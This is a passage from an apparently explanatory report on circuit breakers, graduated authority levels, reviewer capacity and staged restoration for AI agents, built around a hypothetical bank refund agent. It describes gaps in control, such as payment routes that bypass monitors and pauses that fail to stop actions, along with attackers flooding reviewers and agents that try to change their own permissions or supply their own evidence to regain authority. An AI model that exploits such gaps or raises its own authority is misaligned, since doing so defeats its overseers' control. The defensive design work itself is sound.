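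Firms also raised a customer's total limit without noticing, for example by giving the customer several accounts, user IDs or trading platforms, each with its own threshold. The refund agent's total limit would rise in the same way if each of its helpers had its own limit.

Some firms also raised thresholds temporarily and never reset them. They did this before busy events such as an index rebalancing, when funds trade heavily to match a changed stock index. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) again lists firms that changed limits during the day without proper approval or recorded reasons, or did not make sure that temporary changes reverted. Neither publication reports how many firms made each mistake.

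The report recommends a process for requesting, approving, reviewing and documenting temporary increases, and for restoring the original limits. The system that enforces the fee-day level of $2,600 should therefore include an end time for it, so that nobody has to remember to lower it.

Who can change a limit matters as much as the limit itself. SEC staff say that a broker's exclusive control of its limits includes any change during the day. Applied to the bank, that means neither the agent nor its vendor may change a limit. A risk manager outside the agent's team could own the limits, with a deputy on duty whenever the agent is running. The product team can ask for an increase but can't approve it.

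The limits may also need to change after a trip. SEC staff allow a broker to modify a threshold that has blocked orders if the circumstances justify it and the broker follows its supervisory procedures and records the reasons. At the invented bank, the person on duty might find that a fee posted a day early and approve another $1,000 for valid claims. That approval must account for the remaining tolerance. If the breaker tripped at $12,000 and refunds reached $13,200 before they stopped, only $1,800 remains, less than the $3,000 needed to cover another overshoot at the capped rate. The extra refunds should go through the reservation ledger, or an employee should pay them by hand.

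A limit also has to stop the action. FINRA found firms using "soft" blocks that displayed a warning but didn't stop orders over the threshold. At another firm, a customer could enter one more order over the limit before the block took effect. Soft blocks can still suit uncertain triggers, such as a jump in rate. For soft blocks, FINRA recommends written steps for employees, a recorded reason for each release and a review of those reasons by a separate supervisor. If employees release nearly every alert, the bank can use their recorded reasons to recalculate the threshold.

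## Reducing an agent's authority in steps

An authority level is a defined set of actions, ceilings and approval duties that applies to the agent at a given time. Intermediate levels let the bank respond to a doubtful alarm with a mild restriction. If a breaker can only switch the refund agent off, the bank must either stop the agent at every doubtful alarm or set the thresholds so high that only a disaster would reach them.

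### Six levels for the refund agent

| Level | What changes technically | Harm it stops | Service it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing: refunds up to $50, at most 12 a minute | Single large refunds, extreme bursts | None |
| Slower | The payment system cuts the cap to one refund a minute | Rapid spread to many customers | Delays when demand exceeds 60 an hour |
| Lower ceilings | The refund limit falls to $25, larger refunds go to an employee, and the agent loses its bulk-correction tool | Large losses from one action | Customers owed more than $25 wait |
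| Approval | The agent loses its payment credential and can only put prepared refunds in a queue | Wrong refunds that a reviewer recognizes | Every customer waits for a reviewer |
| Read-only | The agent keeps only a lookup credential, and refund requests go to employees | All changes to accounts | Employees prepare and pay every refund |
| Suspended | The bank revokes every credential and routes customers elsewhere | Wrong answers and exposure of private data | Everything the agent did |

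At the normal cap, the agent could pay out as much as $36,000 an hour if no other control stopped it. Slowing it to one refund a minute reduces this to $3,000, and lowering the refund limit to $25 reduces it further to $1,500. The $25 limit has little effect on refunds made under the faulty policy, because they average $20. The slower rate is much more effective, limiting them to about $1,200 an hour, compared with $800 on an ordinary day.

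The payment system itself has to enforce each level of authority. If the bank only removes the refund tool from the model's tool list, a helper agent may still have the payment credential, or another tool may call the same payment function.

Read-only access protects balances, but an agent with a faulty policy can still wrongly tell thousands of customers that they qualify for a refund. If the agent's information about fees is wrong, the bank should also stop it from answering questions about them.

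At the invented bank, the breaker could move the agent to the slower level and alert an employee when the refund rate jumps. It could also lower the ceilings when refunds reach $2,000 in an hour. A false trip on a fee day would then delay some refunds without stopping them. In a real fault, the agent would keep paying refunds, so these levels need a time limit. If no employee responds within 30 minutes, the breaker moves the agent to the approval level, after at most 30 more refunds worth $750 in total.

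The agent must lose its ability to pay refunds on its own as soon as it reaches the daily level of $12,000. The $3,000 left in the tolerance is needed to cover the overshoot, so no intermediate step can let unreviewed refunds continue.

### Why lowering is free and raising is not

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a rule for changing an agent's authority while it works. When a user grants authority, the grant fixes a ceiling *B*, the set of effects the agent may ever produce under it. Later, at time *t*, the system proposes some authority *Q*(*t*), and the authority actually in force is

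*P*(*t*) = *Q*(*t*) ∩ *B*

The intersection (∩) contains only what is in both sets, so it excludes any part of a proposal that goes beyond the ceiling. The system may always accept a reduction, but it may accept an increase only on the kind of evidence the grant specifies. Only a new grant from the user can replace *B*.

In a fuller version of the rule, each grant also has a budget of actions, and the system uses the smaller of the proposed budget and the ceiling. The bank can treat its other limits the same way. Suppose the ceiling is $50 a refund and 12 refunds a minute, and the breaker has reduced the agent to $25 and one a minute. With good evidence, a proposal for $100 and six a minute would give the agent $50 and six a minute. A proposal that raises one limit needs evidence even if it lowers another.

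If an agent can by itself produce the evidence needed to regain authority, its ceiling is the only secure limit, because a faulty or hijacked agent could produce the same evidence. The refund agent completed all 7,200 refunds in the faulty hour without an error, so a clean record of completed refunds would have qualified it for more authority. To hold an agent below its ceiling, the bank needs evidence that the agent cannot supply, such as a person's signature.

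The rule permits reductions but doesn't require them. Zhang and Zhang point out that authority will tend to rise to the ceiling and stay there, and they suggest removing permissions that the agent hasn't used for some time. A breaker adds reductions based on the totals. Zhang and Zhang's grants also list which changes to the agent can occur while the grant remains valid. A switch to an unapproved model would suspend the grant even if every total were low.

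The paper contains proofs but no measurements. The proofs assume that every consequential action passes through a monitor the agent can't alter, so a payment route that bypasses the monitor is unprotected.

### A ladder or a profile

A single ladder can restrict too much. If the agent is entering wrong addresses but its refunds are sound, slowing the refunds helps nobody. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, treat a ladder as a summary for executives. Their design, from the research lab of the bank Santander, describes an agent's authority by a profile with eight parts:

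- how independently the agent acts
- the scope of its decisions
- how much is at stake
- whether its actions are reversible
- how quickly people can oversee it
- its exposure to the outside world
- the sensitivity of its data
- how critical its tools are

With such a profile, the bank could remove the address tool and leave refunds at normal.

Their summary ladder has five levels, from one where a person reviews every output before it takes effect to one where people review exceptions afterward. A violation, a drift in the behavior of the whole group of agents, or repeated actions close to the limit of what is permitted can trigger an immediate downgrade or suspension. An upgrade always needs documented human approval. The contraction rule has the same asymmetry, but here a person supplies the evidence.

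de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues tested downgrading in a simulation of 200 credit-scoring components. Each component treated applicants consistently, but a shared signal about losses made them all more cautious toward people with short credit histories. The gap in approval rates between two equally creditworthy groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. When the simulator downgraded the components in the top tenth whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the gap stayed at 5.2. The simulator also applied a direct correction to the components' behavior, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the downgrades. It measured the gap instantly and without error, and it didn't test the five levels. The paper presents the design as a research agenda and doesn't claim that Santander uses it.

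*Distributional AGI Safety* grades its breakers mainly by how many agents they restrict. The mildest response raises transaction costs or limits the request rate for particular fast-moving agents or parts of a market. The strongest pauses all non-essential agent activity across the system. A bank can combine these tiers with the ladder by deciding how far to lower authority and whether to lower it for one agent, every agent on the same model version, or every agent in the bank. The bank would have to list the essential work in advance, because a pause that also stopped fraud checks could do more harm than the fault. These tiers are an untested proposal.

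Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, a framework that came out of the model-risk group at Barclays, propose four steps:

1. The agent keeps working under closer monitoring, and people check its high-risk decisions.
2. It finishes its current task but can't plan a new one.
3. It loses some tools or gets read-only versions.
4. It runs in isolation, where its tools return realistic but fake responses.

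Isolation lets staff study a faulty agent safely, but only while the agent isn't dealing with customers. If the refund agent received a fake confirmation during a live conversation, it would tell the customer that the money was on its way.

The test of *MI9* used 1,033 scenarios. Language models wrote the scenarios and the activity logs, and a language model judged the results. The framework detected 99.8% of violations and blocked 58% of attempts while they were happening. These figures don't show whether moving through the four steps causes less harm than stopping the agent at once.

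### When to skip steps

If the bank's totals are five minutes old, it can't tell whether a step has worked until five minutes after applying it. Suppose it tries the slower level for five minutes, then lower ceilings for another five, before it requires approval. In that time, the refund agent can pay at most five refunds of $50 and five of $25, or $375. If the bank recovers 90% of wrong credits, it loses at most $37.50.

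Now suppose another agent sends transfers of up to $5,000 to other banks, and the same two steps apply, with the limit halved at the second. The agent can send $37,500 in the ten minutes. If the bank recovers 10% of that, it loses $33,750, so the breaker should move this agent straight to approval or read-only. A profile lets the bank restrict one kind of action at a time, so an agent that handles both transfers and fee credits could lose its authority to send transfers immediately and keep making fee credits slowly.

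The bank should also go straight to suspension if someone else may be controlling the agent, because a hijacked agent with read-only access can still copy customer data. Immediate suspension is also justified if the agent tries to change its own permissions.

Wang and colleagues are more reluctant to stop an agent. They reserve emergency termination for critical violations that milder steps have failed to contain, because an abrupt stop can also do damage, for example by leaving a trading agent's positions unhedged. But if the harm is a series of settled transfers, the money will be gone by the time the milder steps have failed. It is better to decide in advance what a safe stop means for each agent. For the refund agent it means no further payments, while for a trading agent it may mean allowing only trades that reduce its positions.

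### How many reviewers approval needs

Approval seems safe because a person sees every refund, but it depends on how many refunds there are. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the constraint as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of cases in a period, *L* the time a proper review takes and *C* the reviewers' available time. If a review takes three minutes, 40 refunds an hour need 120 minutes, which occupies two reviewers completely. At the normal cap of 12 a minute, the agent can prepare 720 refunds an hour, which need 2,160 minutes, or 36 reviewers. With only two, the bank could review one case in 18 properly or give each case ten seconds.

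If the reviewers checked every case properly, the queue would grow by 680 cases an hour. After one hour, a customer with a valid claim at the back of the queue would wait 17 hours. Requiring human approval therefore also means lowering the rate at which the agent submits cases.

Even 40 refunds an hour is too many for two reviewers. It would fully occupy them, and because cases arrive unevenly, they would never catch up after a busy spell. With a third reviewer, the average wait is under a minute and a half, according to a standard queuing calculation that assumes random arrivals and variable review times. The slower level's cap of one refund a minute would fully occupy all three reviewers, so the bank should lower it to about 50 an hour. Customers who have complained should come first in the queue so that they don't wait behind refunds the faulty agent prepares from its customer list.

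For three hours on a fee day, 100 customers an hour qualify for refunds, but three reviewers can handle only 60 an hour. At the end of the three hours, 120 customers are waiting, and clearing the backlog takes another six hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load in advance. When the load exceeds it, the institution must add delay, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Tracking how long proposals have been waiting and what share of them reviewers reject would help the bank notice the problem early.

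The same framework would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions without a reviewer. At the invented bank, this could exempt refunds under $10 from review, but that would also let through the 5,000 wrong credits of $1. Exempt refunds need their own limit on how many customers can receive them.

Reviewers also tire as they handle more cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five cases a day with one that sends 500, and argues that by the 300th routine approval the person is ready to keep approving. Three reviewers sharing the refund agent's 400 daily cases would each see about 133. Even without fatigue, reviewers agree only to a limited extent. When people labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not, their agreement score was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

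Asking the reviewer a narrow question would help more than asking whether a refund looks risky. For example, a reviewer who compares a refund with the edited policy will find that the refund qualifies and approve it. The reviewer needs to know that the breaker has tripped and to see an earlier version of the policy.

### Work already under way

When the breaker lowers the agent's authority, some refunds are already in progress, and the software that runs the agent may not stop them. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the approval pauses, cancellations and time limits in six widely used agent frameworks. Five could pause for approval before an action, but in all five, pausing one action didn't hold back another that the agent had started in the same step. If the refund agent asks for approval of one refund while issuing another, the second customer may have the money before anyone answers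 the request.

In tests designed to provoke the fault, with real language models running on unmodified frameworks, actions went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The fault rarely mattered in ordinary customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, because the models made changes one at a time. Khan also found actions that finished after the software had reported a cancellation or timeout. He proposes a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. Provided that no action could bypass it, the gate blocked all the failures he had measured, adding about a millisecond per change.

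Shajari gives each version of an agent's authority a number, called an epoch, and attaches the current number to every approved action. Suppose the refund agent has 30 approved refunds in a queue under epoch 41 when the breaker lowers its authority and starts epoch 42. The payment system compares the numbers, rejects all 30 refunds and requires a new decision on each. A local gateway rejected outdated trades this way in a prototype with a simulated broker. The prototype didn't test the hardest case, in which authority changes at the moment a payment commits.

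Canceling a task or revoking a credential doesn't reliably stop work that is already queued either. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a remote worker program that has accepted a message from an agent before the shutdown. The worker can still carry out the message after the controller has received confirmation that the task is canceled, revoked the credential and seen the agent's process end. In the paper's tests, a scheduled action went through in two runs that relied on cancellation and in one that only withdrew the original authority. When the service responsible for carrying out the action also had a barrier against the old authority, it rejected the action. The tests were few and used no outside services.

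Zhu and Wang also require that the answer to whether the old authority has stopped working be yes, no or unknown. A timeout counts as unknown, never as yes.

When a breaker trips during a batch, the payment system should finish the account it is working on, so that no customer is left with half a correction, and then start no more. Suppose the breaker trips at 20:30 during the approved job to refund a $10 fee to 3,000 customers, after the agent has credited 1,800. The system should record which accounts are complete, so that the other 1,200 customers still get their refund and the first 1,800 don't get it twice. It shouldn't reverse the 1,800 credits automatically, because the trip doesn't prove they were wrong.

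A retry should follow the agent's current authority level, even if the agent made the first attempt at a higher one. The software should first look up what happened to the original payment, which needs only read access. Resuming after a pause can also repeat finished work. Khan found that one framework design reran the actions from before the pause, so a refund could go out twice if the payment system didn't recognize the refund's number.

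### When another agent takes over the task

A restriction on one agent is easy to bypass by accident. Suppose the refund agent can no longer issue refunds, and the software that assigns work passes its failed refunds to the disputes agent. That agent also has a refund tool and still has its normal authority, so it issues the faulty refunds instead.

The restriction therefore has to follow the task. Every refund can carry a label for the workflow and case it came from, and the payment system can apply the lower level to that label whichever agent makes the request. Helpers need the same treatment. In Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, an agent that delegates work can pass on only permissions it has itself:

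scope of helper ⊆ grant to helper ∩ scope of parent

Here ⊆ means that the helper's scope includes only permissions found in both its own grant and its parent's scope. This limits a helper when it starts. If the breaker later restricts the parent, it must also restrict the parent's helpers that are already running, as *MI9* proposes.

Programs shared between workflows are harder to restrict. If one payment program serves both the refund and disputes workflows, shutting it down stops valid dispute payments, but leaving it running may let it finish the refund agent's old requests. Zhu and Wang would let the program continue only with work that has separate, current authority. At the bank, the program could make a dispute payment that had its own approval while the refund requests waited.

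Other agents may have used the faulty agent's output before the breaker tripped. Zhan and colleagues tested this in a smart home, where a planning agent gave an assistant a schedule with a bad entry. When the alert came after the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the planner's output stopped none of the 13 faulty lamp commands. Their system traced which agents had used the bad entry and stopped all 13, while an unrelated automation agent kept working.

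A more selective version blocked only the lamp commands and let the assistant keep answering questions, but about 33 of its answers drew on the bad schedule. That may be acceptable for a lamp, but a wrong answer about a fee can mislead a bank customer, so a bank should also block answers that rely on faulty data. The method also needs an alert that correctly identifies where the fault began, and the experiments gave the method that information.

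### Keeping service going

Restricting an agent can harm customers, some of whom may need a $50 refund to pay a bill that day. One source in the November Hindustan Times report said banks had begun preparing for this by testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

The refund agent normally receives about 67 requests an hour and approves 40. If the bank suspends it, employees must decide all 67 without a prepared case. At six minutes each, an hour's requests take 402 minutes of work, which requires seven employees. The approval level requires only three, which is a good reason to use it instead of suspension when the fault allows.

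Simple software can handle some of the requests. For example, it might refund a fee of up to $10 if the bank charged it twice on the same day and the customer has had no other refund that year. If 40% of requests met these rules, five employees could handle the rest. The rules must not come from the policy file that the agent reads, or one bad edit would affect both the software and the agent. These refunds must also count toward the workflow's total.

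*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends always leaving a share of decisions to employees, so that they stay practiced enough to take over.

### Tripping the breaker on purpose

A breaker also gives an attacker a way to interrupt service. The refund agent normally pays $800 an hour, so another $1,200 reaches the hourly level of $2,000. Twenty-four customers with valid $50 claims could do that by complaining in the same hour. A dozen could reach the trigger of 15 refunds in five minutes.

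Mild first steps reduce the reward for deliberately triggering a breaker. If the breaker only slows the agent to 60 refunds an hour, the agent can still process the usual 40, provided the bank limits how many requests each customer can have waiting. Separate limits for each workflow prevent a flood of fee complaints from stopping card disputes. An attacker would have to push several workflows toward their own limits to reach the bank-wide limit.

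Attackers can also target the reviewers. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) catalogues threats to the people and systems that supervise AI, including flooding the oversight system with requests and attacking the network its staff depend on. An attacker might also flood the queue to hide one large fraudulent refund among hundreds of routine ones. The bank can give each workflow its own reviewers and send unusual cases to a separate queue, where a burst of ordinary complaints can't bury them.

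Finally, an attacker may trip the breaker deliberately because the backup is easier to cheat. If the simple rules allowed refunds of up to $50 with fewer checks than the agent made, the attacker would profit by forcing the bank to use them. The backup should have lower limits than the agent on each refund and on the total, and employees should handle everything above those limits.

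## Restoring authority after an incident

Suppose the bad policy edit happens again with the breaker in place. The refund agent makes 160 refunds before the hourly level takes effect and 30 more at a slower rate, and then the breaker removes its authority to make payments. The 190 refunds total about $3,800. The bank should then, in this order, preserve the evidence, settle pending payments, list the affected customers, correct their accounts, find and fix the cause, and return the agent's authority in stages.

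### Preserving the evidence and settling payments

Undoing the latest change at once can destroy evidence or spread the fault, as it did at Knight Capital. Before anyone repairs the refund agent, the bank should copy its logs, instructions, policy file and tool list, along with the limits in force during the incident. It should also record the exact model version, because a vendor may replace the model before the investigation ends.

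*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes rules for governing robots after deployment. The rules would keep the raw logs, which nobody can alter, separate from the record of what a robot may currently do, which people can revise. If an employee at the bank later judged a refund wrong, the log entry would stay unchanged and the judgment would go into a case file.

The reservation ledger may still list payments with no recorded outcome. Suppose it shows 186 confirmed refunds and six pending. Employees look up the six refund numbers in the payment system and find that four reached customers and two never started. If they had canceled all six pending entries, the running total would be $80 too low and four customers would be missing from the list of people to contact.

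| Reservation ledger | Payment system | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Paid | Confirms the reservation |
| Pending | Never started and no longer can | Cancels the reservation |
| Pending | Unknown | Keeps the amount reserved and doesn't retry |
| No reservation | Paid | Looks for a payment route that bypasses the breaker |

The last case is the most serious, and the agent shouldn't regain any authority to pay until the bank has closed that route.

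The agent's saved work may also be unsafe to reuse. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) give the example of an agent that saves an approved document and then an edit that fails a required check. After an interruption, software that restores the latest save resumes from the failed edit. They propose that the system choose the saved state and the next action together, and stop if no combination meets the rules. For example, the approved document may be a good state to resume from, but repeating an outside call whose outcome is uncertain may still be unacceptable.

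In small tests on files, an agent could start from a saved version that the rules excluded and still finish with a correct result, so checking only the result would miss the bad choice. The researchers supplied the rules, so the tests don't show how a system would recognize a bad saved version by itself.

The refund agent's faulty saved state is the queue of refunds it prepared after the policy edit. The bank should discard that queue and start again from the customers' original requests. It should also delete any notes the agent saved about who qualifies, or the agent could keep applying the old policy after the repair.

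### Listing every affected customer

The list of affected customers should start from the policy edit, which may have happened hours before the breaker tripped. It should come from the payment system and include every customer whose account or record the agent changed. It should also include customers the agent told they qualified, even if it changed nothing on their accounts or records, since they may be expecting money.

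Employees then check each refund against the correct policy. Suppose 20 of the 190 were valid, which leaves 170 wrong refunds worth $3,400. At six minutes each, checking and correcting all 190 cases takes 19 hours, so ten employees can finish in about two hours. Reversing all 190 automatically would save some of that time but take money from 20 customers who were entitled to it.

### Why reversing an entry may not undo the harm

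A wrong entry can set off other events before the bank reverses it. Suppose an agent wrongly takes a $50 fee from a customer who has $40. The balance falls to −$10, and the bank's $35 overdraft fee takes it to −$45. The next day, the customer's $30 phone payment fails, and the phone company adds a $10 late fee.

Reversing the $50 brings the balance to $5. Without the error, the customer would have had $10 left and a paid phone bill. The bank still owes the customer a refund of the $35 overdraft fee and should cover the $10 late fee, and the $30 phone bill has to be paid. The bank can recalculate the account day by day as if the error had never happened, then refund every fee and interest charge that disappears. Its records won't show the phone company's late fee, so it has to ask the customer about costs outside the bank.

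Reversing a wrong refund can do harm. If a customer received $20 by mistake and has only $5 left, taking back the $20 leaves the account overdrawn by $15 and could trigger an overdraft fee. The bank should switch off overdraft fees for these corrections, tell customers before it takes the money, and offer them time to repay. It may let some customers keep the money, but it should then count that money as a loss.

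### Santander's duplicate payments

Santander UK had to clean up a much larger error after Christmas Day 2021. *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day* (Harty, 2021) reported that the bank had made 75,000 duplicate payments, totaling £130 million, to people and companies that worked for or with 2,000 of its business customers. Santander blamed a scheduling issue, which it said it had fixed. No AI agent was involved.

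The average duplicate was about £1,700. Each one repeated a genuine payment, so a check on the recipient and the amount would probably have found nothing wrong. A check for repeats, or on the total for each business customer, would have been more likely to catch the duplicates.

Santander paid the duplicates from its own reserves, so its business customers lost nothing. But much of the money was in accounts at other banks, including Barclays, HSBC and NatWest, and Santander needed their help to get it back. The Independent reported that Pay UK, which runs the country's main payment systems, was holding talks on how to reverse the payments. Some banks worried that recipients had already spent the money, and one bank was reluctant to take it back if that would push a customer into overdraft.

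According to Finextra's *Santander accidentally sends customers 130m*, other major banks wanted a different process for people who had spent the money and couldn't afford to return it. But an executive at a rival bank expected banks to cooperate, because any of them might need the same help the following month.

Santander also hadn't told firms how to explain the second payment to staff or how staff should repay it, according to a payroll manager quoted in a BBC report that RTC89FM reposted. The manager had at first thought the error was their own. The invented bank could avoid similar confusion by giving its call center a short explanation before contacting the first customer.

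Neville (2022) reported in *Santander profits soar but fraud remains a problem* that Santander had largely recovered the money by February 2, 2022, but gave no figure. If 5% had still been missing, that would have been £6.5 million. Even so, the recovery was much better than the 10% assumed earlier for the invented bank's wrong transfers. Many recipients were employees or suppliers with a continuing relationship to the firm that paid them, which probably made the money easier to recover than if it had gone to strangers.

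### Which error-correction duties apply

A bank's right to take money back may also be less certain than its terms suggest. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 4790677*, a separate UK complaint, Santander returned money from a customer's account, relying on its terms about mistaken payments. The ombudsman pointed out that the terms allowed Santander to return such payments but didn't say it always would, and upheld the complaint in part. A bank that plans to reverse hundreds of credits should therefore be ready to justify each one, especially if the customer disputes that the payment was a mistake.

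In the United States, Regulation E requires banks to investigate and correct errors in electronic transfers to and from consumer accounts. After a customer reports an error, the bank normally has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the disputed amount within those ten business days. New accounts and some types of transfer have longer deadlines. After finding an error, the bank must correct it within one business day.

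If an agent sends a customer's money to the wrong person, these rules probably cover the error. They may not cover a mistaken fee refund, because the official commentary exempts many automatic credits and debits between a bank and its own customer, including error adjustments. The procedures apply when a customer reports an error, not when the bank discovers and corrects one itself. Before an incident, the invented bank should ask its lawyers which of its agent's actions are covered, because the deadlines can start with the first complaint.

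Regulation E also offers a useful model for taking money back. When a bank removes a provisional credit, it must tell the customer the date and amount, and that it will honor checks and preauthorized payments for five business days without charging for a resulting overdraft. The bank could give customers the same protection when it takes back a mistaken refund, even where the rule doesn't require it.

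### Finding and fixing the cause

The immediate cause of the incident at the invented bank is a missing condition in the refund policy. Restoring the condition fixes the agent, but an employee could remove it again, so the bank should also require a second person to approve policy edits.

Eide and Holt would add every confirmed failure to the tests that a system must pass before it regains its authority. The refund agent would have to process the 170 wrong cases again, with payments turned off, and refuse them all. One correct refusal per case isn't enough, because an agent can answer the same task differently each time. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) asked agents to turn questions into database queries and ran each of 42 tasks three times. Depending on the model, answers differed between runs on 38% to 74% of the tasks.

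Some investigations will find no fault in the agent. The breaker may have tripped because a fee posted a day early and many customers had a valid claim. *ARC-2* distinguishes a change in the environment from a change in the system. When the environment changes, the people in charge should review whether the approved limits are still appropriate, because restricting the system would not fix the problem. At the bank, an employee could confirm the early fee, check a sample of the refunds and restore the agent the same morning, without a full recovery process.

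If the bank never finds the cause, the agent could work at the approval level, but it shouldn't go any higher.

### Reset by a timer or by a named person

The simplest way to restore an agent is to switch it back on after a fixed time. Fairvisor's *Circuit Breaker*, the documentation for a commercial spending control, describes both this and a manual reset. The product blocks requests when spending per minute reaches a threshold. By default it never resets automatically, but an operator can set it to reset after a chosen number of minutes, which is ten in the documentation's example of a runaway agent.

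A timer works badly if the fault is still there when it runs out, because the breaker then acts as a rate limiter. Suppose the invented bank uses live counts and trips the breaker at 15 refunds in five minutes, with a ten-minute timer. At its cap of 12 a minute, the faulty agent takes 75 seconds to make 15 refunds, waits ten minutes and starts again. It makes 80 refunds an hour, worth $1,600. This is twice the ordinary amount but below the hourly trip level of $2,000, so the cycle can continue for seven and a half hours before refunds reach the daily level of $12,000.

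Resetting a breaker on a timer is defensible when the problem is likely to clear by itself and a mistaken reset would do little harm. If the breaker slows the agent's balance lookups because a database is overloaded, it can safely try returning them to normal speed after ten minutes. If it stopped refunds only because the reservation ledger was unreachable, it can allow them again when the ledger is back and the totals are complete. The bank should still allow only a few automatic resets a day. Zhang and Liu likewise require a limit on repeated recovery attempts.

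A named person should decide whether to restore an agent's authority whenever a total has exceeded its limit, customers have received wrong payments, or nobody knows the cause of the incident. At the hypothetical bank, that person can be the risk manager who owns the limits or the deputy on duty, as long as whoever decides has the authority to refuse.

Under Article 15 of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm must control how many times an algorithm repeats a trading strategy. After a set number of repeats, the trading system must shut off automatically and stay off until a designated member of staff re-enables it. This breaker trips whether or not anything has failed, so it resembles an impact breaker more than the three-state software breaker. The rule doesn't apply to bank refunds, and it doesn't list what the staff member must check before re-enabling the system.

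The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's securities markets authority (ESMA), treats the limit on repeats as a hard block. Traders may not override it, even with someone else's consent, without a thorough review of the limit. Risk and compliance staff must take part in any change. Traders may not get around a block by splitting the order into smaller ones. A bank that copied these rules would stop its product team from restoring the refund agent by raising the trip level or moving its work to a second agent.

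A named person can still approve a reset without looking at the evidence. Weber and Taneja propose tracking how long each reviewer takes to decide, how often they open the evidence and how often they reject a reset. They treat approvals within seconds, unopened evidence and a quarter without a rejection as warning signs. If the person in charge of the refund agent shows these signs, the bank should assign the reset decision to somebody else.

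### Why restoring needs more evidence than tripping

*ARC-2*, like the ladder from Santander's research lab, requires a person's approval to increase an agent's authority but not to reduce it. Eide and Holt argue that people can easily recover from an unnecessary restriction, while harm from too much authority may be irreversible. For the refund agent, a false trip only delays some refunds, but mistakenly restoring its normal authority could repeat the incident, leaving staff with 190 more refunds to check and more customers to ask for money back.

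The measurements are also less informative after a trip. When the breaker cuts the agent to one refund a minute, the hourly total falls below $2,000 whether or not anyone has fixed the policy. If the breaker restored the agent as soon as the total fell, it could be responding only to the effect of its own restriction. Before restoring authority, the bank needs evidence about the agent's decisions, such as how it handles the 170 customers it should have refused.

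The repair can also introduce new faults. ESMA advises trading firms to consider retesting an algorithm after changes to its decision rules, risk controls or outside data. It warns that several small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. If the bank repairs the policy, rewrites the agent's instructions and raises a limit in the same week, it should test the three changes together.

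### A staged return

*ARC-2* sets out a recovery path with four parts:

1. **Shadow mode.** The system prepares its actions, and a person confirms each one that matters before it takes effect.
2. **Supervised trial.** The system works under full human oversight for a set period and on a set range of tasks.
3. **Audit.** Before the system regains its authority, auditors examine the record of its deviations, the cause of the incident and the repair.
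4. **Revalidation.** A system that has lost its authorization entirely must pass full certification again under current conditions.

Eide and Holt wrote this path for robots and say they have not validated the framework empirically. The audit must end before full authority returns, but the bank should find the cause of the incident before the trial starts, or it may spend days supervising an agent that still has the fault.

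Shadow mode often has a stricter meaning than in *ARC-2*. In Weber and Taneja's version, the old and new methods both run, but only the old method's output takes effect. This suits the refund agent better at first because employees decide each request without seeing the agent's answer, so the answer can't influence them. The bank could combine the two approaches as follows.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Needed to move up | Most it can pay without review |
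|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, one day | Record its answer while employees decide | It refuses the incident cases, and employees can explain every disagreement | Nothing |
| Approval, at least three days | Prepare refunds for a reviewer | 1,200 reviewed refunds with no error, and a finished audit | Nothing |
| Limited, one week | Pay up to $25, one a minute | No trip and no error in a daily sample | About $1,300 in an hour |
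| Normal | Pay up to $50, 12 a minute | | About $5,000 before the hourly level takes effect |

The limited stage needs its own trip level because an agent making one $25 refund a minute can pay out at most $1,500 an hour and would never reach the usual hourly level of $2,000. If the level is set at $1,200 and the data is five minutes old, the agent can pay out $1,325 before the restriction takes effect. A trip at this stage should send the agent straight back to approval, since the bank already has reason to doubt the repair.

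The bank should write down the conditions for each stage before the trial starts. Otherwise, after two expensive days of review, it may decide that 800 clean refunds are enough. It should also check that employees can still take over. Weber and Taneja similarly block a new version until a test confirms that the fallback version still runs.

### What 200 clean refunds can establish

Suppose reviewers check 200 refunds and find no error. The agent could still have an error rate of about 1.5%. If the true rate is *p* and errors occur independently, the chance that *n* refunds are all correct is

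(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a sample of *n* refunds contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Any higher error rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20. For 200 refunds, the limit is 3/200, or 1.5%. At that rate, a day with 400 refunds would include about six wrong ones.

| Reviewed refunds with no error | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong refunds in a 400-refund day |
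|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 6 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 3 |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.4 |

Six wrong $20 refunds a day cost the bank $120, which it might accept. At the same error rate, an agent that makes 400 transfers of $5,000 a day could send $30,000 in wrong transfers each day. The number of clean reviews should therefore depend on how much one error costs. The refund agent's 1,200 reviews take three ordinary days and bring the limit down to one wrong refund a day.

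If the reviewers find one error in the first 200, the upper limit rises to about 2.4%. The bank should find out what caused the error before continuing. If it then changes the agent, the count should start again, because the earlier reviews covered a different version.

The rule also holds only if reviewers notice every error and future cases resemble the sample. If reviewers notice only 70% of errors, the limit for 200 clean reviews rises from 1.5% to about 2.1%, or between eight and nine wrong refunds a day. A sample from three quiet days includes no fee day, when customers may complain about a new kind of fee. The bank could restore normal authority for ordinary days but require approval on the first fee day after the incident.

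Reviewing only issued refunds doesn't reveal customers whom the agent wrongly refused. A hasty repair could easily cause wrongful refusals, for example by making the policy too strict. The bank should therefore also sample refused requests and apply the rule of three to them separately.

### Keeping the counters

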